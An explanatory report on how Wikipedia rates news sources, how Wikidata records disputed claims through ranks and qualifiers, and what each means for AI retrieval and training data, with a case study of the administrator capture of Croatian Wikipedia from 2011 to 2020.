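An administrator who assessed the discussion found substantial evidence that the ADL had published misinformation about the conflict without retracting it. Under the rules, a pro-Israel outlook alone would not have justified the decision. The ADL called the decision part of a "campaign to delegitimize" it, and more than 40 Jewish organizations criticized it. The Wikimedia Foundation replied that it does not intervene in how editors classify sources.

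Editors can still cite the ADL on neo-Nazi groups, for example, so headlines about a complete ban were wrong. But the restriction covers much of what people currently dispute about antisemitism, so it matters more than a list of permitted uses suggests.

### How the neutrality rule became stricter

Editors had disputed the reliability of news sources for nearly a decade before they deprecated the *Daily Mail*. *Rule Ambiguity, Institutional Clashes, and Population Loss* (Steinsson, 2023) explains the delay by looking at who was still editing.

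Steinsson tracked how the opening sections of 63 Wikipedia articles on subjects linked to pseudoscience, conspiracy theories or extremism changed from 2001 to 2020, and rated each version on a five-point scale. At one end, the article treated a fringe view as normal and left out criticism. In the middle, it gave the mainstream view more authority but let the fringe side rebut it. At the other end, it stated the mainstream position as fact and explained what was wrong with the fringe one. The articles shifted clearly toward the mainstream end, and none moved the other way. Early versions of the homeopathy article reported what advocates and critics said. By 2020, its first line described homeopathy as "a pseudoscientific system of alternative medicine".

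The neutrality rule was vague enough to allow both styles. Steinsson describes a fight over it between an "anti-fringe" camp, which wanted to rely on the strongest sources and state their conclusions as fact, and a "pro-fringe" camp, which wanted a wider range of sources and more attribution. Arbitration rulings on climate change in 2005 and pseudoscience in 2006 mostly punished pro-fringe editors, officially for their behavior. New guidelines on reliable sources, fringe theories and medical sources followed between 2005 and 2008, and gave the anti-fringe camp more rules to cite.

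Each victory made the next one easier. Experienced editors know the rules and are more likely to become administrators, so the camp that kept its veterans gained power. Larger groups also had an advantage, because three editors can share the work of reverting one opponent, who has to answer all three and reaches the three-revert limit first. Some of the losing editors kept fighting consensus and were banned, others left or edited less, and some adapted to the new reading of the rules. According to Steinsson, by 2017 too few of the editors who had blocked earlier attempts to prohibit sources were left to stop the prohibition of the *Daily Mail*. Editors deprecated 38 more sources over the next four years.

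These ratings changed the wording of articles as well as their footnotes. If *The New York Times* calls something a conspiracy theory and the *New York Post* disagrees, editors following the older approach would have attributed one view to each paper. Once they rated the *Post* unreliable for such subjects, they could state the *Times*'s description as fact. The article then gives a language model no sign that anyone disagreed, because it no longer includes the words "according to the *Times*".

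The articles had been changing for years before 2016, which counts against the alternative explanation Steinsson considers, that Donald Trump's election and the panic over fake news that year made editors stricter. The *Daily Mail* fits that explanation poorly too, because it was a long-established newspaper, not a fake news site. Steinsson also sampled site-wide votes on how to treat fringe views and found that people who had voted on the pro-fringe side left at a higher rate.

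He has strong evidence that the content changed on the subjects he chose, although he chose them because they involve fringe views. His explanation is less certain because his pro-fringe camp includes editors "more supportive of conspiracy theories, pseudoscience, and conservatism". The study therefore can't separate the loss of editors who defended homeopathy from the loss of those who defended conservative newspapers, which matters because many readers would welcome the first and worry about the second.

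### Effects on citations

Ratings seem to change what editors cite. *Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia* (Baigutanova, Myung et al., 2023) found that references to a source survived a median of 146 days in the year before editors deprecated or blacklisted it, and 45 days in the year after. The share of articles citing any deprecated or blacklisted source fell from 0.95 percent before 2018 to 0.17 percent in March 2022.

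The team also looked at an outside list of 791 false or misleading sites. The share of articles citing those sites stayed at 0.65 percent, which suggests that editors had not simply become more careful about bad sources in general. Still, editors rate a source after arguing about it, and the argument itself may prompt them to remove it. In the most-viewed articles, the use of risky sources had started to fall in 2016, two years before Wikipedia's list of ratings existed. The main analysis also left out the *Daily Mail* and *The Sun* because their status was so disputed, so the results don't cover the best-known case. The researchers counted references, so the results don't show whether editors found a better source for a claim, deleted the claim or left it with no source.

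Editors enforce the ratings unevenly. In a December 2021 exchange in *Reliable sources/Noticeboard/Archive 365*, one editor defended removing a deprecated source on the grounds that better sources existed for the same claims. Another called the removal "obscene" and replied that deprecated "does not mean blacklisted and to be removed on sight". DiResta's *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* cites an analysis by Cornell Tech researchers, which found that 53 percent of Wikipedia's articles on controversial subjects cited at least one generally unreliable source, compared with 85 percent of Grokipedia's.

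The list also covers only a small part of what Wikipedia cites. According to *What did Elon change?* (2025), a comparison of the two encyclopedias, 12.7 percent of Wikipedia's citations go to sources listed as generally reliable, 2.9 percent to those listed as generally unreliable and 0.04 percent to blacklisted ones.

### Agreement between language editions

Most language editions have no such list. In May 2023 only 12 did, and editors were actively maintaining six of them, as Baigutanova, Saez-Trumper and colleagues (2023) found in *A Comparative Study of Reference Reliability in Multiple Language Editions of Wikipedia*. They compared three of the lists with the English one:

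| Edition | Domains on its list | Share also on the English list |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 211 | 17.5% |
| Swedish | 51 | 54.9% |
| Russian | 60 | 15.0% |

These percentages measure how often editors rated the same sources, not whether their ratings agreed. Low overlap is natural if Russian editors mostly argue about Russian websites. But citation practices do differ. Russian and Armenian articles often cite lenta.ru, a Russian news site that English Wikipedia has blacklisted. Chinese Wikipedia often cites huanqiu.com, a Chinese Communist Party tabloid that English editors have rated untrustworthy. In many such cases, the local community had not rated the source or had discussed it without reaching consensus. The *Daily Mail* still had citations in 181 editions.

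Bad sources also seem to spread through translation. A deprecated or blacklisted source cited in an English article is more likely than a reliable one to be cited in the same article in another language. Among articles that cited at least one such source, 73 percent in Uzbek and 58 percent in Hebrew had started as translations, compared with less than 5 percent in large editions such as German and Japanese. A multilingual training set can therefore contain the same weak source many times, in languages with few editors to check it.

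### Whether the ratings build in a slant

In 2025 Sanger called for an end to what he calls Wikipedia's "source blacklists". According to DiResta, a critic of his, Sanger believes that editors accept CNN and *The Washington Post* but avoid *The Federalist* and *The Epoch Times* because of partisan bias, and that Wikipedia has adopted a "globalist, academic, secular, progressive" worldview. He also proposed that Wikipedia allow several articles on the same subject, each with a declared viewpoint.

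Puyu Yang and Giovanni Colavizza, in *Polarization and reliability of news sources in Wikipedia* (2022), studied 29 million citations and found a moderate but systematic lean toward liberal news sources. They could match only 16.6 percent of the citations to a political score, as Johnson and colleagues point out, so the result provides little evidence about the books, journals and other sources that make up much of the rest. Johnson and colleagues add that a lean in citations can come from editors' choices or from the press itself, for example if conservative outlets do less original reporting on a subject. These two causes would need different remedies.

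In reply to the charge, McGrady argues that editors discuss and rate more unreliable right-wing sources than left-wing ones because people try to use them on Wikipedia more often, not because more of them exist. Among left-wing outlets, editors have deprecated Occupy Democrats and consider *Daily Kos* and AlterNet generally unreliable. McGrady also argues that abolishing the list would change little, because editors would still exclude the same outlets under the guideline on reliable sources, but after more arguments. He agrees with one criticism, that the list has encouraged editors to issue general verdicts on sources that need more nuance, which cuts short debates they should have case by case.

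Counting how many outlets from each side have bad ratings can't show whether the ratings are politically biased, because the two sides' outlets may differ in accuracy. A better test would take factual claims from outlets just above and just below the line between reliable and unreliable, hide which outlet published them, and have a politically mixed group check them. None of the studies here did this. Baigutanova, Saez-Trumper and colleagues cite research finding that other organizations' ratings of news sites largely agree with each other, but that is weak evidence against bias if the raters share an outlook.

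The criticism is stronger when it concerns who decides the ratings. If Steinsson is right, many dissenters were already gone when editors voted on most of them. Shi and colleagues found that politically mixed teams wrote better articles, and mixed groups are probably also better at judging sources.

### What a retrieval index could copy

A retrieval index is the collection of documents that a chatbot searches when it answers a question. Its builder has to decide which sites to include and which to prefer. Wikipedia's list of source ratings is a tempting shortcut because it is public and reflects years of argument.

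The simplest way to use the list is to copy its final ratings. *Language-Agnostic Modeling of Source Reliability on Wikipedia* (2024) did something like this to get test data for a statistical model. Its March 2023 copy of the list had 184 generally reliable domains, 137 with no consensus, 178 generally unreliable, 125 deprecated and 569 blacklisted. The researchers labelled the first group reliable, merged the last three as unreliable and dropped the domains with no consensus. That was reasonable for their purpose, but the same labels would cause two problems for a builder who used them to filter an index. About 65 percent of the "unreliable" domains would be there because of the blacklist, which exists mainly to stop spam. The sources that editors could not agree on would disappear, although a system that handles contested claims needs to know about them.

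A filter that removed every source rated generally unreliable would wrongly exclude some useful ones. Wikipedia's editors give that rating to arXiv, the server where scientists post papers before peer review, because its papers are self-published. They make an exception for papers by established experts, and a filter that ignored it would lose much of the current research in physics and AI. The filter would also remove Wikipedia, which is generally unreliable under its own rules because anyone can edit it. Editors use the ratings to decide what to cite in an encyclopedia, but a chatbot also needs access to the *Daily Mail* to answer a question about what the paper reported on an election.

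A builder could instead record each source's rating, the subjects, dates and authors the rating covers, the reasons for it, and when it was last reviewed. With the ADL's record, a system could use the ADL's database to confirm that a symbol exists and look elsewhere for the symbol's history. With CNET's, it could use a review from 2019 and skip an article from 2023. A single label for either site would be wrong for some of these uses. Sources without a rating should stay marked as unrated, since treating them as unreliable would exclude most of what Wikipedia cites. The system would still have to act on the record, for instance by filtering passages before they reach the model, because a label placed next to the text may not affect the model's output.

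Publishing the reasons lets outsiders find mistakes, and an appeal process lets them get those mistakes corrected. 112 Ukraine came off the blacklist because someone could read the 2019 discussion and see that it had never covered the channel. A company that kept its ratings private would probably not have heard about such an error. Appeals take a lot of work, however. The ADL decision took 120 volunteers two months, and a builder with a few paid reviewers could give that kind of attention only to the sources that matter most for the disputed questions its users ask.

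## How Wikidata records conflicting claims

Wikipedia's editors settled the argument over the Velm with a sentence saying that the national fisheries agency disputes the review's finding. Wikidata's editors fill in fields instead of writing sentences, so they need one field for a claim, another for whoever disputes it, and a way to tell software which of two conflicting values to use. Wikidata provides all three, but the easiest way to retrieve its data omits most of them.

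### The parts of a statement

Each thing that Wikidata describes, such as a person, a painting or a city, has an entry called an item. Editors describe the item with statements, each with up to six parts. The example below comes from *On assessing weaker logical status claims in Wikidata cultural heritage records* (Di Pasquale, Pasqual and colleagues, 2024), except for the last two rows, which show typical contents.

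| Part | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Item | The thing described | *Madame Antoine Arnault*, a painting |
| Property | The kind of information | Creator |
| Value | The information itself | Jean-Baptiste Regnault |
| Qualifier | A detail about the claim | Nature of statement: disputed |
| Reference | Where the claim comes from | A museum catalogue |
| Rank | Which values software should take first | Normal |

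A property can have several values without conflict. Barack Obama has two children, so the property "child" has two values on his item. But if a painting's item lists two creators, they may have worked together, or sources may disagree about who painted it. Software can tell the difference only from the qualifiers and ranks.

Every statement starts at normal rank. Editors can raise it to preferred if it is the most current value or best represents a consensus. They can lower it to deprecated if it is known to be wrong, or if people once believed it but it was never true. For example, editors deprecated the date 1504 for *The Lamentation*, a print by Albrecht Dürer. A city's population figure for 1950 should not be deprecated, because it was correct at the time.

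Editors can also record that a value, such as Shakespeare's date of birth, is unknown, or that there is no value, as for Elizabeth I's children. Both are more informative than an empty field, which may only mean that nobody has filled it in.

Several qualifiers can mark a dispute:

- "Statement disputed by" names a person or organization that rejects the claim.
- "Nature of statement" and "sourcing circumstances" take values such as "disputed", "hypothesis", "allegedly" and "circa".
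- "Reason for preferred rank" and "reason for deprecated rank" explain an editor's choice of rank.

Wikidata's statements, references and qualifiers are enough to record the dispute over the Velm. An item for the decline in salmon could have the property "has cause" with the value "Velm Dam", the 2018 review as its reference, and a qualifier to show that the fisheries agency disputes it. A second value, "warmer water", would have the agency's report as its reference. The qualifier value "mainly" could represent the review's claim that the dam caused "most of the decline".

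Under Wikidata's guidance, which Di Pasquale and colleagues quote, community consensus determines the main value in a dispute, and editors can add other views as additional values. If there is a consensus, its value should get the preferred rank.

### What a query returns

Software can request Wikidata's content in full or in a simplified form that Wikidata's developers call "truthy". For each property, the simplified form returns only the preferred values, or all the normal ones if none are preferred. It never returns deprecated values. It also omits ranks, qualifiers and references, according to the code documentation in Scrutinizer's *TruthyStatementRdfBuilder*.

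The painting *Madonna with the Blue Diadem* shows the effect. Editors have recorded two creators:

| Creator | Rank | In the full data? | In the simplified data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gianfrancesco Penni | Preferred | Yes | Yes |
| Raphael | Normal | Yes | No |

A program that uses the full data can report that people once attributed the painting to Raphael, but the simplified data contains only Penni's name.

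A dispute can disappear even when the simplified data includes every value. Giacomo Balla's painting *Abstract Speed + Sound* has a normal-rank statement that it is part of a triptych, with the qualifier "possibly". No other value outranks this statement, so the simplified data includes it, but omits the qualifier and so presents the claim as certain.

The simplified form is also the one a beginner is likely to use. In Wikidata's query language, putting `wdt:` before a property returns the simplified values in one step, according to course slides from UMBC, a university in Maryland. To get the rest, a programmer must use `p:` to reach the statement, then `ps:` for its value and `pq:` for its qualifiers, with further terms for its rank and references. Bulk downloads also come in both forms, according to Wikimedia's *RDF binding*.

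Simplified data is useful for tasks such as charting city populations, which need one current number for each city rather than every census since 1800. But the filter that removes old census figures also removes rival claims.

### A disputed territory

Consider an invented island, Orrin, which Estmark governs and Westmark claims. A careful editor might fill in its "country" property like this:

| Value | Rank | Qualifiers | Reference |
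|---|---|---|---|
| Estmark | Preferred | Start time: 1974; statement disputed by: Westmark | Estmark's census |
| Westmark | Normal | Nature of statement: disputed; statement disputed by: Estmark | Westmark's constitution |

A full query returns everything in the table, and a simplified query returns one word, "Estmark".

Changing the ranks changes the answer but never shows that the claim is disputed. If both statements have normal rank, the simplified query returns "Estmark" and "Westmark", which could also describe an island that the two countries share. If an editor deprecates Westmark's claim, the query returns "Estmark" again. That would also misuse the deprecated rank, which is meant for known errors and not for claims that a government still makes.

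A Wikidata record can also include values that applied only in the past. The record reproduced in Wikidata for Digital Preservation's *Salfit* lists the Ottoman Empire as a country of Salfit, a city in the West Bank, with qualifiers giving the dates 1517 to 1918. Unless editors have given a later country the preferred rank, the simplified data will include the Ottoman Empire with no sign that it is out of date.

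Some AI tests already use single answers of this kind. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates the size of language models from how many facts they can recall, and takes some of its questions from Wikidata. An audit of the questions found that the expected answer was Ukraine for Cape Plaka, in Crimea, and Vietnam for Loaita Cay, in the South China Sea. China and the Philippines also claim Loaita Cay. The researchers either dropped such questions, as they did with Loaita Cay, or kept Wikidata's answer. Before the audit, a model could have lost a point for calling the cay disputed, even though that is the better answer.

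Natural Earth, a free set of map data that many programming tools use, records the opposite for Crimea. Its sovereignty field for the region contains "Russia", although a neighboring field contains the region's Ukrainian code. When the software engineer Ivan Dobrovolsky asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for maps of Europe, all three showed Crimea as Russian. Dobrovolsky traces this to Natural Earth in *Why AI believes Crimea is Russian*, an opinion article for the *Kyiv Independent*.

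Dobrovolsky describes the Russian label as contamination. Natural Earth's published policy is to map who controls a place in practice, and under that rule Crimea is labeled Russian because Russia has occupied it since 2014. Under a rule based on international recognition, it would be labeled Ukrainian. A program that reads only the one field gets no information about which rule produced the label, and neither does a person looking at the map.

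### How often editors record disputes

Di Pasquale and colleagues measured how often Wikidata's editors use these tools. They downloaded records for about three million cultural works and, for comparison, 2.4 million stars and galaxies and 1.2 million items chosen to reflect Wikidata as a whole. They then counted statements with what they call weaker logical status, including those left out of the simplified data, those with an unknown value, and those with a qualifier expressing doubt or imprecision.

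| Items | Statements | Share with weaker status |
|---|---|---|
| Visual art | 12.9 million | 1.8% |
| Texts | 4.6 million | 0.4% |
| Film and audio | 17.1 million | 0.3% |
| Stars | 27.5 million | 27.4% |
| Galaxies | 14.4 million | 5.0% |
| Random selection | 61.8 million | 1.8% |

Even these low figures for culture overstate disagreement. In visual art, unknown values and the word "circa" make up more than 90% of the total. Excluding "circa", only 3,988 of the 12.9 million statements (about one in 3,200) have a qualifier such as "probably" or "disputed". Among film and audio items, many of the statements left out of the simplified data are old social media follower counts. The high figure for stars mostly reflects repeated measurements, especially of brightness.

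A low count could mean there is little to dispute, so the team compared Wikidata with RKD, a specialist catalogue of Dutch and Flemish art. Scholars have since discarded 27,247 of RKD's 317,165 attributions of paintings to artists, or about 8.5 percent. Wikidata had 340,661 attributions for paintings of the same period that were not in RKD, and 448 of these, or 0.13 percent, were discarded.

The comparison is imperfect. Art historians have probably studied the paintings in RKD more closely, so they have more old attributions to discard. The team also counted a Wikidata attribution as discarded only if the simplified data left it out, which misses cases where rival artists both have normal rank. But neither problem seems big enough to explain a gap of about 65 to 1, so Wikidata is probably missing many old attributions that art historians know about.

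One likely reason is that editors delete superseded values when they should lower their rank. On Wikimedia Phabricator, where developers track bugs and requests, an experienced editor complained that most new users don't notice ranks. The editor had seen dozens of cases where people added statements with the wrong rank, deleted statements they should have deprecated, or deleted ones that someone had already deprecated. Deleting a deprecated value also removes the warning that it is wrong, so the next person to find the value in an old book may add it again.

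Editors who do use the tools use them inconsistently. Some give a discarded attribution the deprecated rank, while others leave it at normal and mark its replacement as preferred. In the cultural records, between a quarter and two-thirds of deprecated statements include a reason for the rank, depending on the type of work, compared with fewer than 1 percent of preferred statements. Di Pasquale and colleagues found 419 different values for "sourcing circumstances" and 200 for "nature of statement", many of them overlapping. For example, an editor can choose among "hypothesis", "hypothetically" and "scientific hypothesis", so a program searching for doubtful claims has to check for all three.

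Two other sources also report that explicit disputes are rare. *Semi-automatic Assessment of Multiple Viewpoint Representation in Wikidata* (2026) looked for six mechanisms that editors can use to present more than one view, and found multiple viewpoints on a relatively small share of items. *Controversies in Wikidata*, a Wikidata Quality Days talk on the "statement disputed by" qualifier, described the qualifier's use as limited.

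### Which qualifiers change a claim

Qualifiers as a whole are common. Wikidata had 1.62 billion statements on January 1, 2025, and about 20 percent of them had at least one qualifier, according to Falquet and Aljalbout (2026), in *Understanding Wikidata Qualifiers*. They wanted to classify the most important ones, but the number of uses was a poor guide. "Astronomical filter", for example, qualifies 33 million statements, nearly all of them about the brightness of stars. They therefore multiplied each qualifier's frequency by a measure of diversity, D:

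D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of the qualifier's use that goes to property i. A qualifier whose use is split equally between two properties has a D of 2. With a 90/10 split, D falls to about 1.4. Before calculating the shares, Falquet and Aljalbout adjusted for how common each property is, so that one very common property wouldn't dominate them.

The 300 qualifiers with the highest scores cover 99.6 percent of all uses. Falquet and Aljalbout sorted them into four groups by what they do to a statement:

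- **Context** qualifiers limit where or when a claim holds. One of IBM's official websites is official only for Germany.
- **Uncertainty** qualifiers show how firmly anyone knows the claim. Wikidata names Constantine of Preslav as the creator of the Cyrillic script, with the qualifier "hypothesis".
- **Structural** qualifiers complete a value that makes no sense alone, such as the pressure at which a liquid boils at a given temperature.
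- **Additional** qualifiers give extra information, such as the role an actor played in a film.

A developer who has to shorten Wikidata's records can use these groups to decide what to cut. Removing an actor's role leaves the claim about the film intact, but removing "hypothesis" changes the claim about Cyrillic. For contested claims, the developer should also keep some of the additional group, because Falquet and Aljalbout place the reasons for ranks in that group.

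Uncertainty qualifiers can appear almost anywhere, so they are hard to handle with a few special rules. Their average diversity is about 34, compared with 7.5 for qualifiers that complete a value. A program that checked for doubt only on creators and dates would miss it on causes, locations and much else.

### Arguments between editors

Counting edit wars is a poor way to find disputes on Wikidata. In *Agreeing and Disagreeing in Collaborative Knowledge Graph Construction*, Koutsiana, Yadav and colleagues (2023) sampled 567,220 items with a total of 11.2 million edits. Reverts made up 0.05 percent of the edits and "undo" actions 0.06 percent. A controversy score based on mutual reverts, like the one Sumi and colleagues built for Wikipedia, would therefore detect very few disputes.

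The low number of reverts on Wikidata doesn't mean that editors agree. Most statements have never been challenged, or possibly even read by a second person. Koutsiana and colleagues cite research showing that 95 percent of items had only one editor. Only 0.02 percent of items had a discussion page, compared with 27 percent of Wikipedia articles in an earlier study.

The team therefore looked for arguments on the project's central discussion pages. They took 23 discussions from each of three categories: requests for comment, proposals for new properties, and proposals to delete properties. One researcher read all 69 and judged 21 to be controversial. Thirteen of those 21 (62 percent) ended without consensus, compared with 18 of the other 48 (38 percent).

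With only 21 cases, the true rate for controversial discussions could plausibly be between about 40 and 80 percent. The finding also doesn't show that Wikidata is worse than Wikipedia at settling disputes. Im and colleagues found that about a third of the Wikipedia requests for comment they studied went stale, but their sample included easy questions as well as hard ones.

Twenty of the 21 arguments were about how to organize and source the data. Four were about whether a fact was accurate, including three that were about both. Editors argued, for example, about whether "developer" and "programmer" should be separate properties. In another discussion, which ran to 73 posts over six months, they debated whether they could cite Find a Grave, a website written by volunteers, for dates of death. The answers to these seemingly technical questions apply to thousands or millions of items at once.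 A decision about how to use the property "country" could affect every disputed territory in the database.

Editors may also argue less about facts on Wikidata because it can record more than one value. Ana and Ben had to agree on one opening sentence on Wikipedia, but on Wikidata each could add a value with a reference and leave the other's alone. They would still have to argue over which value gets the preferred rank, which matters more than it appears to because the simplified data would include only that value.

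### Turning Wikidata into text and vectors

Language models work with text, so developers usually turn Wikidata's statements into sentences before using them. Google researchers did this in 2021 with about 45 million facts to create a training dataset called KELM.

A developer using the simplified data to write about Orrin could say only "Orrin is in Estmark." With the full data, the developer could write "Estmark has governed Orrin since 1974. Westmark disputes this and claims the island." If the first version goes into a training set, the model can't recover the second from it. A developer who starts from the full data can still lose the dispute, for instance by using a template that prints only the item, property and value.

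Retrieval systems often also use an embedding model to turn each text into a vector, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The system turns a user's question into a vector too and looks for the nearest stored ones. This lets a search for "islands two countries fight over" find Orrin even if its record contains none of those words.

The Wikidata Embedding Project lets developers search Wikidata by meaning, without learning its query language. Wikimedia Deutschland, the German organization that develops Wikidata's software, launched it in October 2025 with the AI company Jina AI and the database company DataStax. Developers can also connect AI systems to it through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for giving models access to outside tools and data.

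Vectors record disputes poorly because each one summarizes a whole passage, and adding "possibly" to one statement among fifty will probably change the vector very little. But the vector is only needed to find the right item. A program can then use the item's identifier to fetch the full record from Wikidata, with its ranks, qualifiers and references, and give that to the model. If the program passes along a ready-made summary instead, the model gets only what the summary's writer kept.

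A developer can test any such system on records with known problems. For example, they can check whether it mentions Raphael when asked who painted *Madonna with the Blue Diadem*, and whether it keeps the "possibly" for Balla's painting. If the answers are wrong, the developer can check the retrieved text to see whether the pipeline dropped the information or the model failed to use it.

### Whether a fixed property already takes a side

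Some critics think problems begin before anyone simplifies the data. The geographer Graham (2015) argued in *Slate* that there can be "multiple truths" about Jerusalem's status as a capital, which are hard to fit into one database entry. At the time, Google's information box described the city as "Capital of Israel", although Palestine also claims Jerusalem as its capital.

Heather Ford and Mark Graham traced how facts about cities moved from Wikipedia into Wikidata and Google's database. According to Ford's summary of the work, the Oxford Internet Institute's *Semantic Cities*, the facts lost nuance, their sources became harder to find, and users became less able to challenge them. She also writes that personalized results kept people from seeing that others got different answers. That effect comes more from search engines than from Wikidata.

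Ford and Graham (2016), in *Provenance, Power and Place*, reported that half of Wikidata's statements had no reference and that another 30 percent cited Wikipedia without naming an article. This made their complaint about sources strong at the time, but the figures are now a decade old. Their point about how hard it is to challenge a claim has held up better. A Wikipedia reader who objects to a sentence can check its footnote, edit the sentence or complain on the discussion page. Someone who sees the same claim in a search engine's information box may not know that it came from Wikidata or how to change its rank there.

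Graham is less convincing on the format itself. One Wikidata entry can hold both claims to Jerusalem, with a source for each and the names of those who dispute them, but editors still have to decide what "capital" means. A city can be a capital because a law declares it one, because the government sits there, or because other states recognize it. Editors also have to decide whether to record Westmark's claim to Orrin under "country" or under a separate property, "territory claimed by", where a program that looks up only "country" won't find it.

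Qualifiers can make some of these judgments visible. Falquet and Aljalbout give the example of Řepka, a place recorded as having 13 houses in 1980. The qualifier "criterion used" shows that the figure covers only permanently inhabited houses. The same qualifier on a claim about a capital could show whether the claim is based on law, the seat of government or recognition.

Wikipedia editors make such judgments too, but they can express doubt in the sentence itself. Wikidata records doubt in a separate field, so software can retrieve the value without it.

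Di Pasquale and colleagues propose changes that would make the two harder to separate. They would require a reason for every preferred or deprecated rank, and replace the hundreds of overlapping terms for doubt with a scale of five to seven levels. When no value is clearly better than the others, they would give them all normal rank and leave them out of the simplified data. The current rules don't allow this, because they include normal-rank values whenever there is no preferred one.

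This would leave gaps on maps and in apps that expect every place to have a country, and editors would argue about which claims are disputed enough to leave out. A government could try to get a rival's well-founded claim removed just by contesting it, so editors would need to apply something like due weight before leaving a blank. Even so, a blank would be more useful to a chatbot's developer than "Vietnam" for Loaita Cay, because a program that finds a blank can check the full record.

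## The capture of Croatian Wikipedia, 2011 to 2020

In the dispute over the Velm, Ana and Ben could both count on an administrator who had no stake in the salmon. If every active administrator were instead a friend of Ana's, they could block Ben but not Ana for edit warring, close the request for comment in her favor, and promote another friend whenever they needed help. The neutrality rule would still exist, but only Ana's side would interpret it.

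The best-known case of governance capture happened on Croatian Wikipedia between about 2011 and 2020. In governance capture, a small group takes over a community's rules and offices and then controls the content. The idea comes from political economy, where state capture means that private interests shape a state's basic rules rather than just getting officials to bend the existing ones in their favor.

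### How a few administrators took control

Speakers of Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian understand one another easily, although people disagree about whether these are one language or several. They shared a Serbo-Croatian Wikipedia from January 2002. Separate Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian editions had opened by February 2003, and the shared one stayed open. Editors with opposing views of the region's wars no longer had to agree on one article, because each could work on an edition where most editors already shared their views.

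Editors called bureaucrats appoint administrators, and those called checkusers can see the internet addresses behind accounts, which helps them catch one person using several. A group that holds all three offices can block its critics, choose who else gets to block people, and investigate accusations against itself.

In *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community*, Zarine Kharazian, Kate Starbird and Benjamin Mako Hill use interviews to reconstruct how this happened. Croatian Wikipedia's founders became much less active between 2005 and 2007, and a second generation of administrators took over. For a time, one of them was "practically the only active bureaucrat". Another set up private Discord and Telegram channels, where the group agreed on its positions before presenting a united view on the site. The same administrator also installed friendly colleagues as administrators and two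 more as checkusers. One of those checkusers eventually fabricated account data to try to show that a member of the group was innocent.

The group also used false accounts to rig elections for administrator. One of its most active members, who edited as Kubura, ran about eighty of them. In 2014 only around 150 accounts made more than five edits a month on Croatian Wikipedia, so even a fraction of the eighty could have changed the result of a vote. The Wikimedia Foundation later said the group appeared to consist of real-life friends, political allies and sympathizers, according to The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas*.

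Croatian Wikipedia had no written policy on blocking, so administrators could block almost anyone and find a reason afterward. One blocked an editor for pointing out the site's far-right bias and cited a rule against hate speech. Another editor, who wrote about LGBT subjects, told the researchers that administrators watched for edits on these subjects and repeatedly deleted them over technicalities of language and style. "We have admins who behave like medieval lords," a third editor said. Many editors left, leaving fewer people who might object.

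### The Jasenovac article

During the Second World War, the Ustaše ran Jasenovac, the third-largest concentration camp in Europe. The Ustaše were the Croatian fascist movement that governed a Nazi puppet state from 1941 to 1945 and murdered hundreds of thousands of Serbs, Jews, Roma and political opponents. The English, German, French and Spanish Wikipedias called Jasenovac a concentration and extermination camp, but between 2017 and 2020 the Croatian article called it a "collection and labor camp".

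Someone had already questioned the term "collection camp" on the article's discussion page in 2012. An administrator replied that this was the camp's official name, that "concentration camp" was a colloquialism, and that an encyclopedia should respect its principles. The official name came from the people who ran the camp, though the reply sounds like an ordinary argument about sources. The historian Hrvoje Klasić granted that Jasenovac was partly a labor camp but said that calling it only that was misleading.

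The article also gave scholars' estimates of the number of victims the same weight as the much lower figures of known Holocaust and Jasenovac deniers. A reader who knew nothing about the subject would have thought that experts were divided. Under the principle of due weight, the deniers' figures would have received almost no space. Many of the article's other references were to right-wing media and private blogs.

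This kind of slant is hard to detect automatically. A program that checks whether an article attributes its claims and presents more than one side would probably have passed the passage on victims. The controversy score that Sumi and colleagues built would not have helped much either, because blocked editors can't revert anyone, so an article can look uncontested once a group has driven out its opponents.

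Random checks can miss it too. In a 2011 study, Kubelka and Šoštarić had 24 subject experts compare 250 Croatian Wikipedia articles with their counterparts in the national *Croatian Encyclopedia*. The experts judged 91 percent of the Wikipedia articles neutral and only 2 percent not neutral. The study dates from early in the capture, so later articles may have been worse. But most articles in any encyclopedia are about subjects such as rivers and chemical elements, which a nationalist has little reason to rewrite. A developer who wants to find this kind of bias has to sample contested subjects.

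Milekić (2018), in *Croatian-language Wikipedia*, wrote that revisionism had become part of mainstream rhetoric in Croatia and that the encyclopedia had come to promote and even inspire it. Its prevalence in Croatian society excuses very little about the edition, since Croatian historians, newspapers and a government minister were among the edition's loudest critics.

### Why the complaints took so long to work

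Editors began complaining about the edition in about 2007, and the press began reporting the complaints in 2010. In September 2013 critics started a Facebook page to expose the edition, and the daily *Jutarnji list* covered the matter on its front page. Two days later, Croatia's education minister told pupils and students to avoid Croatian Wikipedia and use English Wikipedia or another major edition. Jimmy Wales said that complaints about the edition were "nothing new" and repeated his view that splitting Croatian from Serbian had been a mistake.

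Editors also opened a request for comment that year on Meta-Wiki, where the different editions discuss shared business. The group kept control for another seven years. The few people with authority across all editions rarely step in. Appeals within Croatian Wikipedia went to the administrators they were about, and most of the people who received appeals outside it couldn't read the articles. The administrators answered these outside appeals with what the Foundation's investigator later called "well-known disinformation tactics", such as changing the subject to other people's faults and discrediting those who complained.

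In November 2020, volunteers used another request for comment to ban Kubura from every Wikimedia project. The Record credits the Foundation with this ban, but *Croatian Wikipedia*, an article by Smallbones in Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper *The Signpost*, traces it to the request for comment. It probably helped that the case included false accounts as well as disinformation, because people who know nothing about Croatian history can still judge whether one person is running dozens of accounts. In March 2021, other members of the group lost their administrator powers.

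The Foundation commissioned an outside expert, a native speaker who stayed anonymous, to examine what had happened. The investigation began in February 2021, after the ban, and led to the 61-page Wikimedia Foundation's *Croatian WP Disinformation Assessment* (2021), published that June. Its author concluded that ideologically driven users had dominated the edition, and blamed the split of 2003 for depriving the new communities of the variety of views that consensus normally depends on. According to Smallbones, the author made three recommendations:

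- Croatian editors should keep rebuilding their own governance, with outside help if they need it.
- The editions in the related languages should choose administrators and other officers together.
- They should consider merging back into one Serbo-Croatian Wikipedia.

The author also warned that the banned administrators might return under new names, and called the failure of the appeals on Meta-Wiki a weakness of the whole movement. Jan Eissfeldt, the Foundation's head of trust and safety, conceded that the Foundation "did not adequately understand some of the unique risks", particularly the risks of having separate editions for one shared language.

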